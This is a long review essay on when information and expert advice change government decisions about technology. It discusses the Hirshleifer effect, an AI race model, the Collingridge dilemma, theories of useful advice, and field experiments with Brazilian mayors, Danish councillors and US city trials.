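Hirshleifer (1971) argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a community whose members can trade with each other but can't change what they produce should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone at once what the future holds. The news can even do harm if it comes before people have insured themselves. Economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect.

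Suppose two farmers live on opposite banks of a river. Every year the river floods one bank, and each bank is equally likely to flood. A field produces a harvest worth 100 if it stays dry and nothing if it floods. The benefit each farmer gets from her income is its square root, so the first 50 matters more to her than the second, and she dislikes risk. On her own, her benefit is √100 = 10 half the time and 0 the other half. The average is 5, the same benefit she would get from a certain income of 25. If the two farmers agree in spring to split the harvest equally, each is certain of an income of 50.

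If a forecaster announces which bank will flood before the farmers have agreed to share, the farmer on the dry bank no longer has a reason to share, so there is no deal. Judged from before either farmer knew which bank would flood, the announcement reduces each one's prospects from 50 to the equivalent of 25.

Each farmer would still like to be the only one who knows. She could agree to share when her own field was going to flood and find an excuse when it wasn't. If the other farmer suspected nothing, their prospects would be worth:

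| Who knows before the deal | Farmer A | Farmer B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 73 | 12.5 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |

Farmer A would therefore pay for private information even though it leaves the pair worse off, and so would Farmer B.

The example depends on the farmers having no use for the forecast except to refuse insurance. If the warning let the threatened farmer save more than about 17 of her 100, both farmers would be better off with the forecast than with the insurance. They could also have both the forecast and the insurance if they signed the agreement before the forecast came out. Governments may face a similar timing problem. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead in a technology have a reason to agree to share its benefits, but the eventual leader has less reason to agree once it knows.

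*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

Teams that know more can take fewer precautions. Suppose two teams are racing, each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either team's capability, both take full precautions, because cutting safety would raise their chance of winning by too little to justify the danger. If each knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety to stay competitive. The average chance of disaster is then 33%, and it rises to 42% if both teams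 know both capabilities.

The last figure comes from close races. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, s its safety level, and e the enmity between the teams, which runs from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. It will stay behind only if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader will be overtaken if its safety level is above Δ/e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

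Under the same formula, the average chance of disaster with full knowledge would drop from 42% to about 23% if enmity fell from 1 to 0.5.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also compare unknown, private and public capabilities in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and their results qualify the conclusion about information. They find that rivals who learn through disclosure that they are close cut corners to win, but rivals who learn that they are far apart may stop competing. The second effect appears in the example above, where the leader takes full precautions in the quarter of races in which it is ahead by at least 1. They also find that races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

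These models show that information can be harmful, but they don't show how often it is. They also concern information about rivals, and assume that every team already knows how dangerous its technology is. The same teams might be more careful if they learned that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought.

### When the evidence comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many jobs, businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the 1900s that considered the effects of the motor car and worried most about the dust from unpaved roads.

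The example of the ministry that licenses technologies shows how delay can reduce a report's value. A perfect report is worth 60 to the ministry if it arrives before the decision. Suppose it arrives after a technology has spread, when withdrawing a harmful one would still prevent the loss of 200 but would cost 150. The report then saves only 50 on each harmful technology, so it is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15. If withdrawal costs 200, the report is worth nothing. The ministry would be better off with the 80% accurate report in time, worth 34, than with a perfect report that came late.

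The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies a similar idea to AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

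Some companies and politicians benefit when decisions wait for more evidence. Casper and colleagues point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which calls for more evidence helped each industry delay regulation. A company can cause such delays without denying a risk or opposing research, because it can keep asking for a little more proof. Sarewitz makes a related complaint that politicians don't have to defend inaction as their own choice as long as they can say they are waiting for more research.

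Still, a request for more evidence can be sincere, and it isn't wrong just because an industry gains from it. Regulations also become hard to change once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them, so Collingridge's problem applies to early regulation too. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that a government can reverse cheaply. The triggers that Bommasani and colleagues want governments to agree on in advance would also make it harder to keep raising the standard of proof.

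Judging by the ministry's numbers, lateness is also not an argument against information in general, because a government that expects to learn too late has more reason to pay for rough information early. Lateness is a stronger objection to offices that take years to produce a thorough report.

### What the sceptics should expect to see

If interests, values and incentives decide, better information should leave most contested choices unchanged. Officials might commission, read and quote reports, but mostly ones that support what they already planned. Information should make more difference on uncontroversial technical questions, or where officials can change course without losing money, allies or face. Changing what officials gain from a policy should affect their choices more than giving them better information about it.

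In the models of insurance and races, by contrast, people respond strongly to information, but their responses hurt everyone. A sceptic could therefore attribute an unchanged choice to interests, and a changed choice that turned out badly to rivalry. Sceptics have to say beforehand which of the two they expect in a given case, or their view could explain either result.

An unchanged choice doesn't prove the sceptics right either, since the official may never have seen the report or may have had good reason to keep her plan. Evidence for their view has to come from cases where officials received information that counted against their plans, understood it, and had time to act on it.

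## The view that information helps only under certain conditions

Other researchers think that information can change a government's choices, even when it is unwelcome, but that much depends on who produces it, how and when. Officials may ignore a finding from one office and act on the same finding from another. These researchers would change the relationship between those who produce information and those who use it. The two views already described lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks ignorance is the main obstacle would pay for better studies, and someone who blames interests would change what officials gain or lose from a policy.

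### Relevant, credible and fair

Cash, Clark and colleagues gave the view its best-known form in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), followed by a journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that decision-makers use advice only if they consider it salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a choice they have to make and arrives in time, credible if it seems scientifically sound, and legitimate if the process behind it seems fair because it took account of the values and concerns of the people affected.

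A shortfall in any one of these can make the advice useless. Governments were the main audience for the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review from the 1990s, but they had little interest in the questions its scientists chose and largely ignored it.

One audience can also trust a report that another doubts. State officials may trust a groundwater survey because the state's best geologists wrote it and other scientists reviewed it, while local landowners doubt it because they think the geologists don't understand conditions on their land.

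Farmers in south-west Nebraska draw their water from the High Plains Aquifer, which shows signs of over-pumping. Since the 1970s, a local water district has worked with the county's agricultural advisor to arrange computer modelling of the aquifer. Farmers and officials choose the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or if farmers grew wheat instead of corn. Federal and university scientists build the models, and the district's technicians measure the wells. In Texas, several districts were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no close ties to scientists and lacked the evidence to convince local people or to choose between possible rules.

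This comparison supports the theory only weakly, because Nebraska and Texas differ in many other ways. It also covers only the models, and Cash and colleagues do not show that Nebraska's farmers pumped less water or that the district chose good rules.

Accuracy is not one of the three conditions either. Credibility here means what the audience believes about the advice, so a mistaken study could meet all three conditions and mislead a government. Better decisions, as opposed to more influential reports, also require accuracy.

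### When improving one thing damages another

An office that works closely with politicians learns which questions matter to them, but outsiders may suspect that the politicians shaped the answers. If the office keeps politicians away to protect its reputation, it may answer questions that nobody in government is asking. Consulting more of the people affected can make a study fairer, but can also make it less relevant to the choice the government faces.

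Plant breeders developing crops for farmers in poor countries used to keep those farmers out of their trials, because they wanted standardised experiments that other scientists would respect. The resulting crops often did not suit local conditions, or did not taste or store the way farmers wanted.

Working with officials can be worth some loss of accuracy if it makes them more likely to listen. For example, a ministry that licenses technologies would gain more by following half of the reports from an office that is right 80% of the time than by following a quarter of the reports from an office that is right 95% of the time.

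Sometimes a fairer process is also more accurate. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, government scientists estimated their size using catches from offshore boats. They had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen reported. The fishermen complained that this was unfair, and the collapse suggests that the scientists had also left out some of the best evidence.

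Making information more relevant can also make it more credible. A forecasting centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands, set up in 1994, asks local water managers and farmers what they need to know about El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. It combines their measurements with global models to predict, for example, how the flow of a particular stream will change. Local people can use such a forecast, and they find it easier to believe because it describes a place they know. In southern Africa, farmers often received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them. Some might also have lacked the means to act on them, a problem that better communication would not have fixed.

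Blair (2021), in *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, proposes six similar tests for the bodies that advise the US Congress. Their advice should be authoritative, objective, independent, relevant, useful and timely. Blair uses "independent" to mean free from the influence of vested interests, whereas Cash and colleagues want the people affected to take part. In technology policy, the people affected are often the ones with vested interests. A company that makes driverless cars has an interest in how a city regulates them, but it also has to follow the rules and knows more about its cars than the city does.

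### Different ways to use a study

Carol Weiss, who spent years studying research and policy in the US government, thought that people who complained about unused research had too narrow an idea of use. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes the kinds of use she distinguished. Research can settle a choice directly, slowly change how officials see a problem, or give people arguments for a position they already hold.

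Weiss thought research rarely settled a choice. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, research can do so only through an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". Officials must face a well-defined decision, have the authority to make it, and need information to make it well. The research must address the right question, give a clear answer, arrive while they are deciding, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests. If each of these eight circumstances held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold only about 17% of the time. Weiss found that studies with a direct effect usually influenced minor, narrow decisions.

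Weiss thought research more often influenced policy by changing how people thought about a problem. A legislator who has picked up Collingridge's idea that technologies become harder to control as they spread might insist on a licence the government can withdraw. The legislator may not remember where the idea came from, and no evaluator could trace the vote to a particular study. But oversimplified and false ideas spread in the same way, and Weiss warned that the result could be "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment.

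Research can do some good even when officials use it only to argue for their side. The National Research Council argues that when one side in a debate cites evidence, its opponents find it harder not to respond to it, so evidence gains a larger role in the debate over time. This is a reasonable hope when some legislators are undecided. But in the dispute over Mexican maize that Sarewitz describes, both sides had plenty of scientific evidence and neither persuaded the other.

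These distinctions make the effect of advice harder to measure. Counting changed votes will miss most of its gradual influence, and counting citations will include many that officials used only to argue for a position they already held. Asking officials may not help much, because they probably can't separate the different uses in their own thinking.

### Advisors who widen the choice

The political scientist Roger Pielke classifies advisors by how they affect the range of options. In one of his examples, recounted in American Scientist, a visitor asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet, and a "science arbiter" answers whatever questions the visitor has, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant. An "honest broker" gives the visitor information about all the restaurants.

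Pielke thinks experts can only be advocates or brokers when the facts are uncertain and people disagree about values, according to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society of scholars who study science. Many decisions about new technology meet both conditions. Advocates try to narrow the choice, as the climate scientist James Hansen does when he says that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. Brokers try to widen it, and they are more often organisations than individuals, perhaps because a group can more easily represent several points of view.

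The licensing example shows how much a new option can be worth. Suppose an advisor suggests letting the company operate in one region for a year, which would lower the average result by 20 but show for certain whether the technology was harmful. The ministry would then license only safe technologies, for an average result of 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, compared with 10 without advice and 44 if it followed the 80% accurate report. If the ministry can run the trial, the report adds only 0.4, because the trial already shows whether the technology is harmful. An advocate of an outright ban would have no reason to mention the trial.

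Pielke accepts open advocacy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he says a government may not need a broker if competing advocates together cover the available options. He is more critical of "stealth" advocates, who present their political preferences as science. If officials discover this, they may stop trusting other scientists too.

A real broker can't describe every option, however, because a city may have thousands of restaurants and a government has a great many ways to regulate a technology. Someone must choose which ones to include, and that choice depends partly on values. The broker's list is therefore open to the same complaints about fairness as any other advice.

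### Finding the missing condition afterwards

Critics can object that this view can be made to fit any outcome. If a government ignores a report, a defender of the view can always say that the report came too late, lacked credibility or left somebody out, and if the government acts on it, that the report must have been relevant, credible and fair enough.

Cash and colleagues are open to this objection. They say that the minimum levels vary between issues and over time, and that their point is "simply that they exist", not where they are. They also admit that they have not found a formula for balancing the three conditions.

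Later researchers have often used the theory to explain successes they already knew about. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* looks back at regional centres that help governments use satellite data. It attributes the centres' legitimacy to respected local institutions, their credibility to leading scientists and their relevance to the users who helped design the services. This may be true, but much the same could probably be said of many failed projects.

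Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016), in *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge*, tested the conditions against cases with different results. They studied efforts to inform conservation policy by estimating what nature provides to people, such as clean water or protection from storms. According to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*, they surveyed decision-makers and used expert reviews of 15 cases, all using the same software. Legitimacy was associated with policy impact more often than credibility or relevance was.

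With only 15 cases, this result is suggestive at best. Decision-makers may also have judged the research more favorably because they had acted on it. The result does not show that credibility matters less in general. If the shared software made nearly all of the studies credible enough, differences in credibility would no longer predict which ones had an effect. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily the theory can be reconciled with a result that seems to contradict it.

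To make the theory testable, researchers could have independent judges rate each report before the government decides, and say in advance what rating counts as high enough. If highly rated reports then changed no more decisions than the rest, that would be evidence against the theory.

An experiment could go further by giving some officials findings tied to a choice they were about to make, and others a general summary of the same findings. Within each group, half would learn that the affected parties had helped to design the study, and half that they had not. If the theory about minimum levels is right, relevance and fairness should each have little effect alone but a large effect together. If each makes advice somewhat more persuasive, either should help without the other.

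The last condition on Weiss's list is that research must not run counter to strong political interests. People who hold the middle view concede much of what the sceptics claim if they keep this condition. To drop it, they have to show that timely, trusted and fair advice sometimes changes a choice against the wishes of powerful people.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions:

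| Question | If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle | If interests, values and incentives decide | If information needs the right conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do officials change their choices when shown evidence? | Often, especially if they knew little before, and even when the evidence is unwelcome | Rarely on contested issues, unless the evidence supports what they want | Yes, if it bears on a choice they control, arrives in time and comes from a source they trust |
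| Do standing advisory offices change laws? | Often, and legislatures without one make more avoidable mistakes | Rarely, because legislators mostly quote reports that suit them | Sometimes on technical details, and more often by changing how legislators see a problem |
| Do accurate forecasts reach decisions? | Yes, once forecasters have proved their accuracy | Only where officials gain from using them and do not fear blame | Only where forecasters answer the officials' own questions and someone brings the answers into routine work |
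| Do informed citizens judge better, and do governments listen? | Yes to both, since governments also want to choose well | Values still divide citizens, and governments listen when they already agree | Citizens judge better after balanced briefings and fair discussion, and governments listen if they have agreed beforehand how to use the results |
| Would advice from machines fare differently? | Yes, because it could be cheaper, faster and more accurate | No, because officials would use it to support their existing plans | It could be more timely and relevant, but people would still have to trust it and think it fair |

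Some results would fit more than one view, so the most useful cases are those in which officials receive unwelcome evidence under good conditions. Highly accurate forecasts that went unused until somebody fitted them into an agency's routine would count against the first view. If fitting them in was enough to change contested decisions, without any change in what officials stood to gain, that would count against the sceptics.

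The quality of the evidence also differs between the questions. Researchers can run randomised experiments on officials, but they can't randomly give some countries an advisory office for 20 years. To judge whether such an office changed a law, they have to reconstruct what legislators intended before its report appeared and what else happened before the vote.

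## What officials do when they are given evidence

Several research teams have given evidence to some officials and not others, then compared what the two groups believed or did. They have mostly studied small local choices that hundreds of officials make separately, such as whether to send taxpayers a reminder.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who has considerable power over local policy. In late 2016, many of the mayors about to take office went to a convention in Brasília run by the national confederation of municipalities. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session there. An instructor presented trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes, showed the mayors a sample letter, and gave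 them a printed summary.

Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. About 32% of uninvited municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the share sending them by about 10 percentage points.

Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so comparing attenders with everyone else would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and found a difference of about 4 points. If the session caused all of that difference, its effect on those who attended was about 4 / 0.38, or 10 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points.

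The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. The instructor had said that letters raise tax compliance by about 12%. When interviewers asked officials to guess the effect, those in the uninvited group were wrong by 7 percentage points on average, and attendance cut the error by about a fifth. The mayors' tax officials also became more accurate, although they had not attended the session.

This gives some support to the view that governments mainly lack knowledge. The mayors could already send letters, and some started once they learned that letters work. Mayors who could not run again seemed about as likely to respond to the evidence as the rest, though there were too few of them to be sure.

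But it is less clear whether the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. The session may simply have reminded them that such letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked as well. The mayors also wanted more tax revenue before they arrived. A sceptic can therefore say that they learned of a cheap way to get something they already wanted, which is when sceptics expect officials to use information. The researchers also did not observe how much tax people paid afterwards. They infer from earlier trials that the change was an improvement, including one in Peru in which simple reminders raised compliance by 10%.

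### How far officials change their minds

Researchers can measure how far an official revises her beliefs by asking for her estimate before and after she sees a result:

new belief = old belief + k × (result − old belief)

If k is 0, she ignores the result, and if k is 1, she adopts it outright. An ideal learner sets k by comparing her own uncertainty with the study's:

k = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

Here v₀ is the variance of her old belief and v₁ is the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose she expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5 and her new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is four times hers, k is 0.2 and her new estimate should be 2.4.

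Hjort and colleagues measured these revisions in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then buy the results of an evaluation from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, using tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Some officials received the results regardless of what they offered, so the researchers could also observe those with little interest in them.

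On average, the officials moved their estimates about 31% of the way towards a disappointing result and 33% of the way towards an encouraging one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave no extra weight to results that reinforced an already high or low opinion of the programme. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Those who came to think better of the programme offered more for practical advice on running such a programme.

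In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found more of a bias towards good news. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, such as programme officers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each person estimated a programme's effect on school enrolment and then saw invented results that were randomly chosen to be better or worse than the estimate.

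In one analysis, which left out the most extreme answers, k was 0.17 higher after good news than after bad. It still included some answers that were hard to make sense of, such as those that moved away from the new result. When Vivalt and Coville kept only answers with k between 0 and 1, which were 55% of the total, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. The figures from both experiments are compatible with a true difference of about 0.1, so the two are closer than they look.

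Both teams found that people paid too little attention to how precise a study was. The larger US study of early childhood programmes had about 38 times as many participants as one from Michigan. An ideal learner would have given the larger study 38 times as much weight relative to her old belief, but the Brazilian officials gave it about five times as much. Vivalt and Coville's participants responded too little to confidence intervals, and did better when they saw sample sizes instead.

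Vivalt and Coville simulated how these errors would affect someone who read six studies of a programme, a typical number in development economics. That reader would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, where an ideal learner would expect 4.1, and their range of likely values would be about 31% too narrow. Government policymakers were more certain of their initial estimates than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But researchers' errors in revising their beliefs were not detectably smaller than policymakers' errors.

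Whether such errors matter depends on the decision. Changing an estimate too little does most damage when the original case for a plan was strong. In the licensing example, a "harmful" verdict should raise an official's estimate of the chance of harm from 30% to 63%, and the ministry should refuse a licence if that chance is above one in three. An official who moved only a fifth of the way, to about 37%, would still refuse. If a harmful technology would cause a loss of 100 instead of 200, the ministry should refuse only if the chance of harm is above 50%, and she would have to move about 60% of the way before refusing.

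People may also use uncertainty sensibly when making a choice, even if they handle it badly when making an estimate. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their participants to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw estimates one point higher for cash transfers gave cash transfers 7 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wider confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8 points less and research 6 points more.

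### Reading a table the wrong way

None of these officials had much reason to dislike the findings. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, chose a subject on which politicians disagree, which is whether private companies should provide public services. They emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark in 2014, and 954 took part. The councillors first gave their views on private provision. Later in the survey, some of them saw invented figures like these and had to say which school was performing better:

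| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Private school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

The councillors did not see the last column. Choosing the right school takes some arithmetic, because someone who notices only that 107 is bigger than 47 will choose the wrong one. When the researchers called the schools "A" and "B", about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no clear difference to whether they did.

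With the labels "public" and "private", those views mattered a great deal. Other councillors saw similar figures about road maintenance. The next table gives the estimated share of correct answers among the strongest supporters of each side:

| Which provider did better | Councillors who favour that kind of provider | Councillors who favour the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
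| Public school | 92% | 42% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% |
| Public road provider | 84% | 61% |

In the first three rows, councillors' views had a clearly larger effect than when the providers had neutral names. In the last row, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected roads to be a less political subject than schools, but the words "public" and "private" were enough to make the subject political.

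In a third experiment, more evidence did not narrow the gap between supporters of public and private provision. All the councillors compared public and private rehabilitation after surgery, using one, three or five rows of figures. Every row favoured the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, the strongest supporters of private provision went from 77% correct with one row to 92% with five. The strongest supporters of public provision went from about 50% to 42%, a fall that could have been chance. The extra rows therefore widened the gap, mostly by helping those who already liked the answer. A similar pattern appeared when the public provider was better, but it was not statistically clear.

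This is a simple form of motivated reasoning. A councillor who at first glance sees the answer she hoped for may have no reason to check it, while one who sees an unwelcome answer looks again and does the division. Baekgaard and colleagues can't rule out other explanations. Some councillors may have used the label as a shortcut or drawn on what they already knew about private schools, although the question told them to use only the table.

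The survey also had no penalty for wrong answers, and it did not let councillors answer "don't know". People sometimes treat factual questions in surveys as a chance to express an opinion. A councillor deciding about a real school might take more care, and would usually have staff who could work out the percentages. Still, political experience does not seem to make councillors' views affect their answers less. When 1,006 ordinary Danes took the same survey, their views affected their answers about as much as the councillors' did.

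*Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, by two members of the team, Dahlmann and Petersen, argues that clear evidence still prevails in the long run because few politicians can stay credible while denying it for years. The team's experiments lasted minutes, so they do not test this claim. Even if it is true, it would be of limited use for a technology that spreads faster than politicians change their minds.

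### Cities that did not use their own results

Officials can also understand a finding, have no objection to it, and do nothing. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages, such as simpler wording on a notice about an unpaid fine. Across the trials, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

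For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) contacted every city department that had tested changes to find out whether it later adopted them. Cities went on to use a version they had tested in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had not.

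It mattered far more whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. If the message was new, it adopted it in 6 of 52. The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report imply the following counts:

| | Trial found a significant improvement | Trial did not |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
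| Message was new | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

In the top row, cities seem to have followed the evidence fairly well, although with 21 trials the difference could partly be luck. In the bottom row, cities dropped nearly all the successful messages, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. The cities that dropped new messages sent nothing in their place.

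DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A department that posts a tax notice every year already has a budget, a schedule and someone responsible for it, so better wording goes out with the next batch. A message created for a trial has none of these once the trial ends. The difference was just as large for emails and texts, so printing and postage costs do not explain it. It also appears between trials within the same city, so it does not come only from better-run cities. But the researchers did not randomly assign which messages would be new, and departments that already sent messages may have differed in ways nobody measured.

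The cities lost most of the possible benefit. If every successful change had stayed in use and worked as well as it had in the trial, the average gain would have been 2.7 percentage points. The changes that cities adopted produced about 0.9 points.

These trials suggest that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to adopting successful changes. The evidence came from each city's own residents, the staff had helped to design the trial, and the Behavioural Insights Team had shown them the results. Years later, 14 of the 15 contacts who brought up the results remembered them correctly. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked officials what would help cities adopt successful changes, they ranked attention from senior decision-makers highest and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One official wrote that if managers do not expect staff to evaluate their work, "it falls off their priority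 list".

The trials also raise a problem for the view of Cash and colleagues that advice must be relevant, credible and fair. The city's results probably met all three conditions, since the department had chosen the problem, the evidence came from a randomised trial, and lawyers and other city staff had approved the messages beforehand. Most of the changes still went unused. Apparently, there must also be someone whose job already includes acting on the advice.

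DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar teams, to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected cities to adopt 32% of the changes, which was close to the actual rate. But they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, and the actual advantage was 55 points.

The Brazilian and American results are more alike than they first seem. About 68% of the uninvited Brazilian municipalities sent no reminders. If the session led no municipality to stop sending them, a rise of 10 points means that roughly 15% of those that would otherwise have sent none began to. The US cities kept 12% of their new messages. The Brazilian result seems like a success and the American one like a failure mainly because people expected less of a mayor who had listened to a talk than of a city that had run its own trial.

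DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session worked better in places that already sent letters, but another explanation fits the data about as well.

### Research in what legislators say

Legislators are harder to study than mayors because a vote depends on many people and a bill can take years, so researchers have tended to measure how legislators talk about research. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with about 4,000 US state legislators on health committees during the Covid-19 pandemic. Over about a year, three-quarters of them received up to 75 emails from researchers, and the rest received none. Each email linked to a short fact sheet, often on a subject that legislative staff had asked about, and included an offer to answer questions.

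Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more social media posts about Covid-19 that used the language of research. They used technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, in 67% more posts, but wrote 31% fewer posts that mentioned producing or sharing new knowledge. The researchers counted these posts by searching for phrases such as "evidence-based" and "data shows". This method doesn't show whether legislators described the research correctly, and legislators can start using scientific language without changing how they vote.

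The same group had already developed a more personal approach for the US Congress, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Green, Crowley and Scott describe the process in *Federal use of research evidence*. Staff first find out what legislators need to know, then assemble researchers who can respond quickly, and then help the two sides keep working together. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices in a pilot made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, and that a later randomised trial found an effect on the use of research in legislation. The requests suggest that legislators want this kind of help, but a bill can refer to research that did not change its contents.

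An earlier experiment by Scott and colleagues came closer to measuring a decision. They report that legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. Briefings can evidently influence legislators, at least on some bills, but more support is an improvement only if the bill was good.

Outside experiments, legislators' use of research differs by party. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang examined about 640,000 documents that the US government and think tanks published between 1995 and 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, congressional committees cited more science when Democrats controlled them than when Republicans did, and left-leaning think tanks cited more than right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited very few of the same studies.

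Sarewitz would expect this, since he thinks each side in a political dispute can find respectable research to support it. But the parties also care about different problems. Committees on farm subsidies and air pollution would cite different studies even if both read everything with an open mind. The number of citations also doesn't show how much either party learned, because research can be used in the different ways Weiss described.

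### Contested and uncontested choices

The experiments suggest that evidence changes what officials do when the change costs little, meets little opposition, and fits into work they already do. When evidence bears on a political disagreement, officials may misread it.

The first half of this claim is better supported than the second. The studies in Brazil and the US cities measured what governments did, while the Danish study measured how councillors read a table about imaginary schools. None of these experiments gave officials real evidence against a plan they were committed to and then tracked whether they went ahead. Only that kind of experiment could show whether interests and values usually outweigh evidence.

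It is also hard to tell whether a policy stalls because people disagree about it or because it is difficult to carry out. Contested policies tend to be expensive and to need new staff and new rules, so they would often stall even if everyone agreed about the evidence. The US trials show that inertia can be a major obstacle even without political opposition. A researcher who saw a government ignore a report on a controversial technology might blame ideology when the report had never reached anyone responsible for acting on it.

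These two obstacles call for different remedies. A government can counter inertia by deciding, before it commissions a study, who will act on the result and with what budget. It can try to counter motivated reasoning by changing how people read evidence. Vivalt and Coville mention experiments in which policy staff interpreted evidence better after discussing it with each other, after training in statistics, or when using decision aids. Making people explain their conclusions to others also reduces some biases, but Baekgaard and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for this comes from students and ordinary citizens. A politician who has to explain herself to voters might become more careful, or might stay closer to the party line.

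Simple changes in presentation might prevent some mistakes. The Danish councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. If an analyst had done it for them, they would have been less likely to misread the table by accident, though they could still have questioned the survey or decided that parents' satisfaction was the wrong measure.

### How much applies to technology

Very few of these studies concern technology. DellaVigna and colleagues list 11 studies of whether governments and firms adopt what evidence supports, and only one is about AI. In that study, researchers trained 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan on AI and measured their support for using it in policy. Support for a technology is different from willingness to restrict it, or to change course after reading a report that it is dangerous.

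The officials also had unusually good evidence, from randomised trials of the reminder letters themselves. A government deciding whether to license a new kind of AI system has no such trials, because the effects it worries about have not happened yet. The Danish councillors misread a table that had only one correct reading, so politicians are probably at least as biased when experts disagree about what the evidence means. However, people may not yet have strong views about a technology they have barely heard of, and early evidence could reach them before they take sides.

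Officials may discount foreign evidence less than one might expect. The Brazilian officials offered as much for evaluations from the United States as for those from Jamaica and Colombia, and gave the American ones no less weight. This is mildly encouraging for governments that must rely on what other countries learn first about a technology, although the officials had no Brazilian study to compare with the foreign ones.

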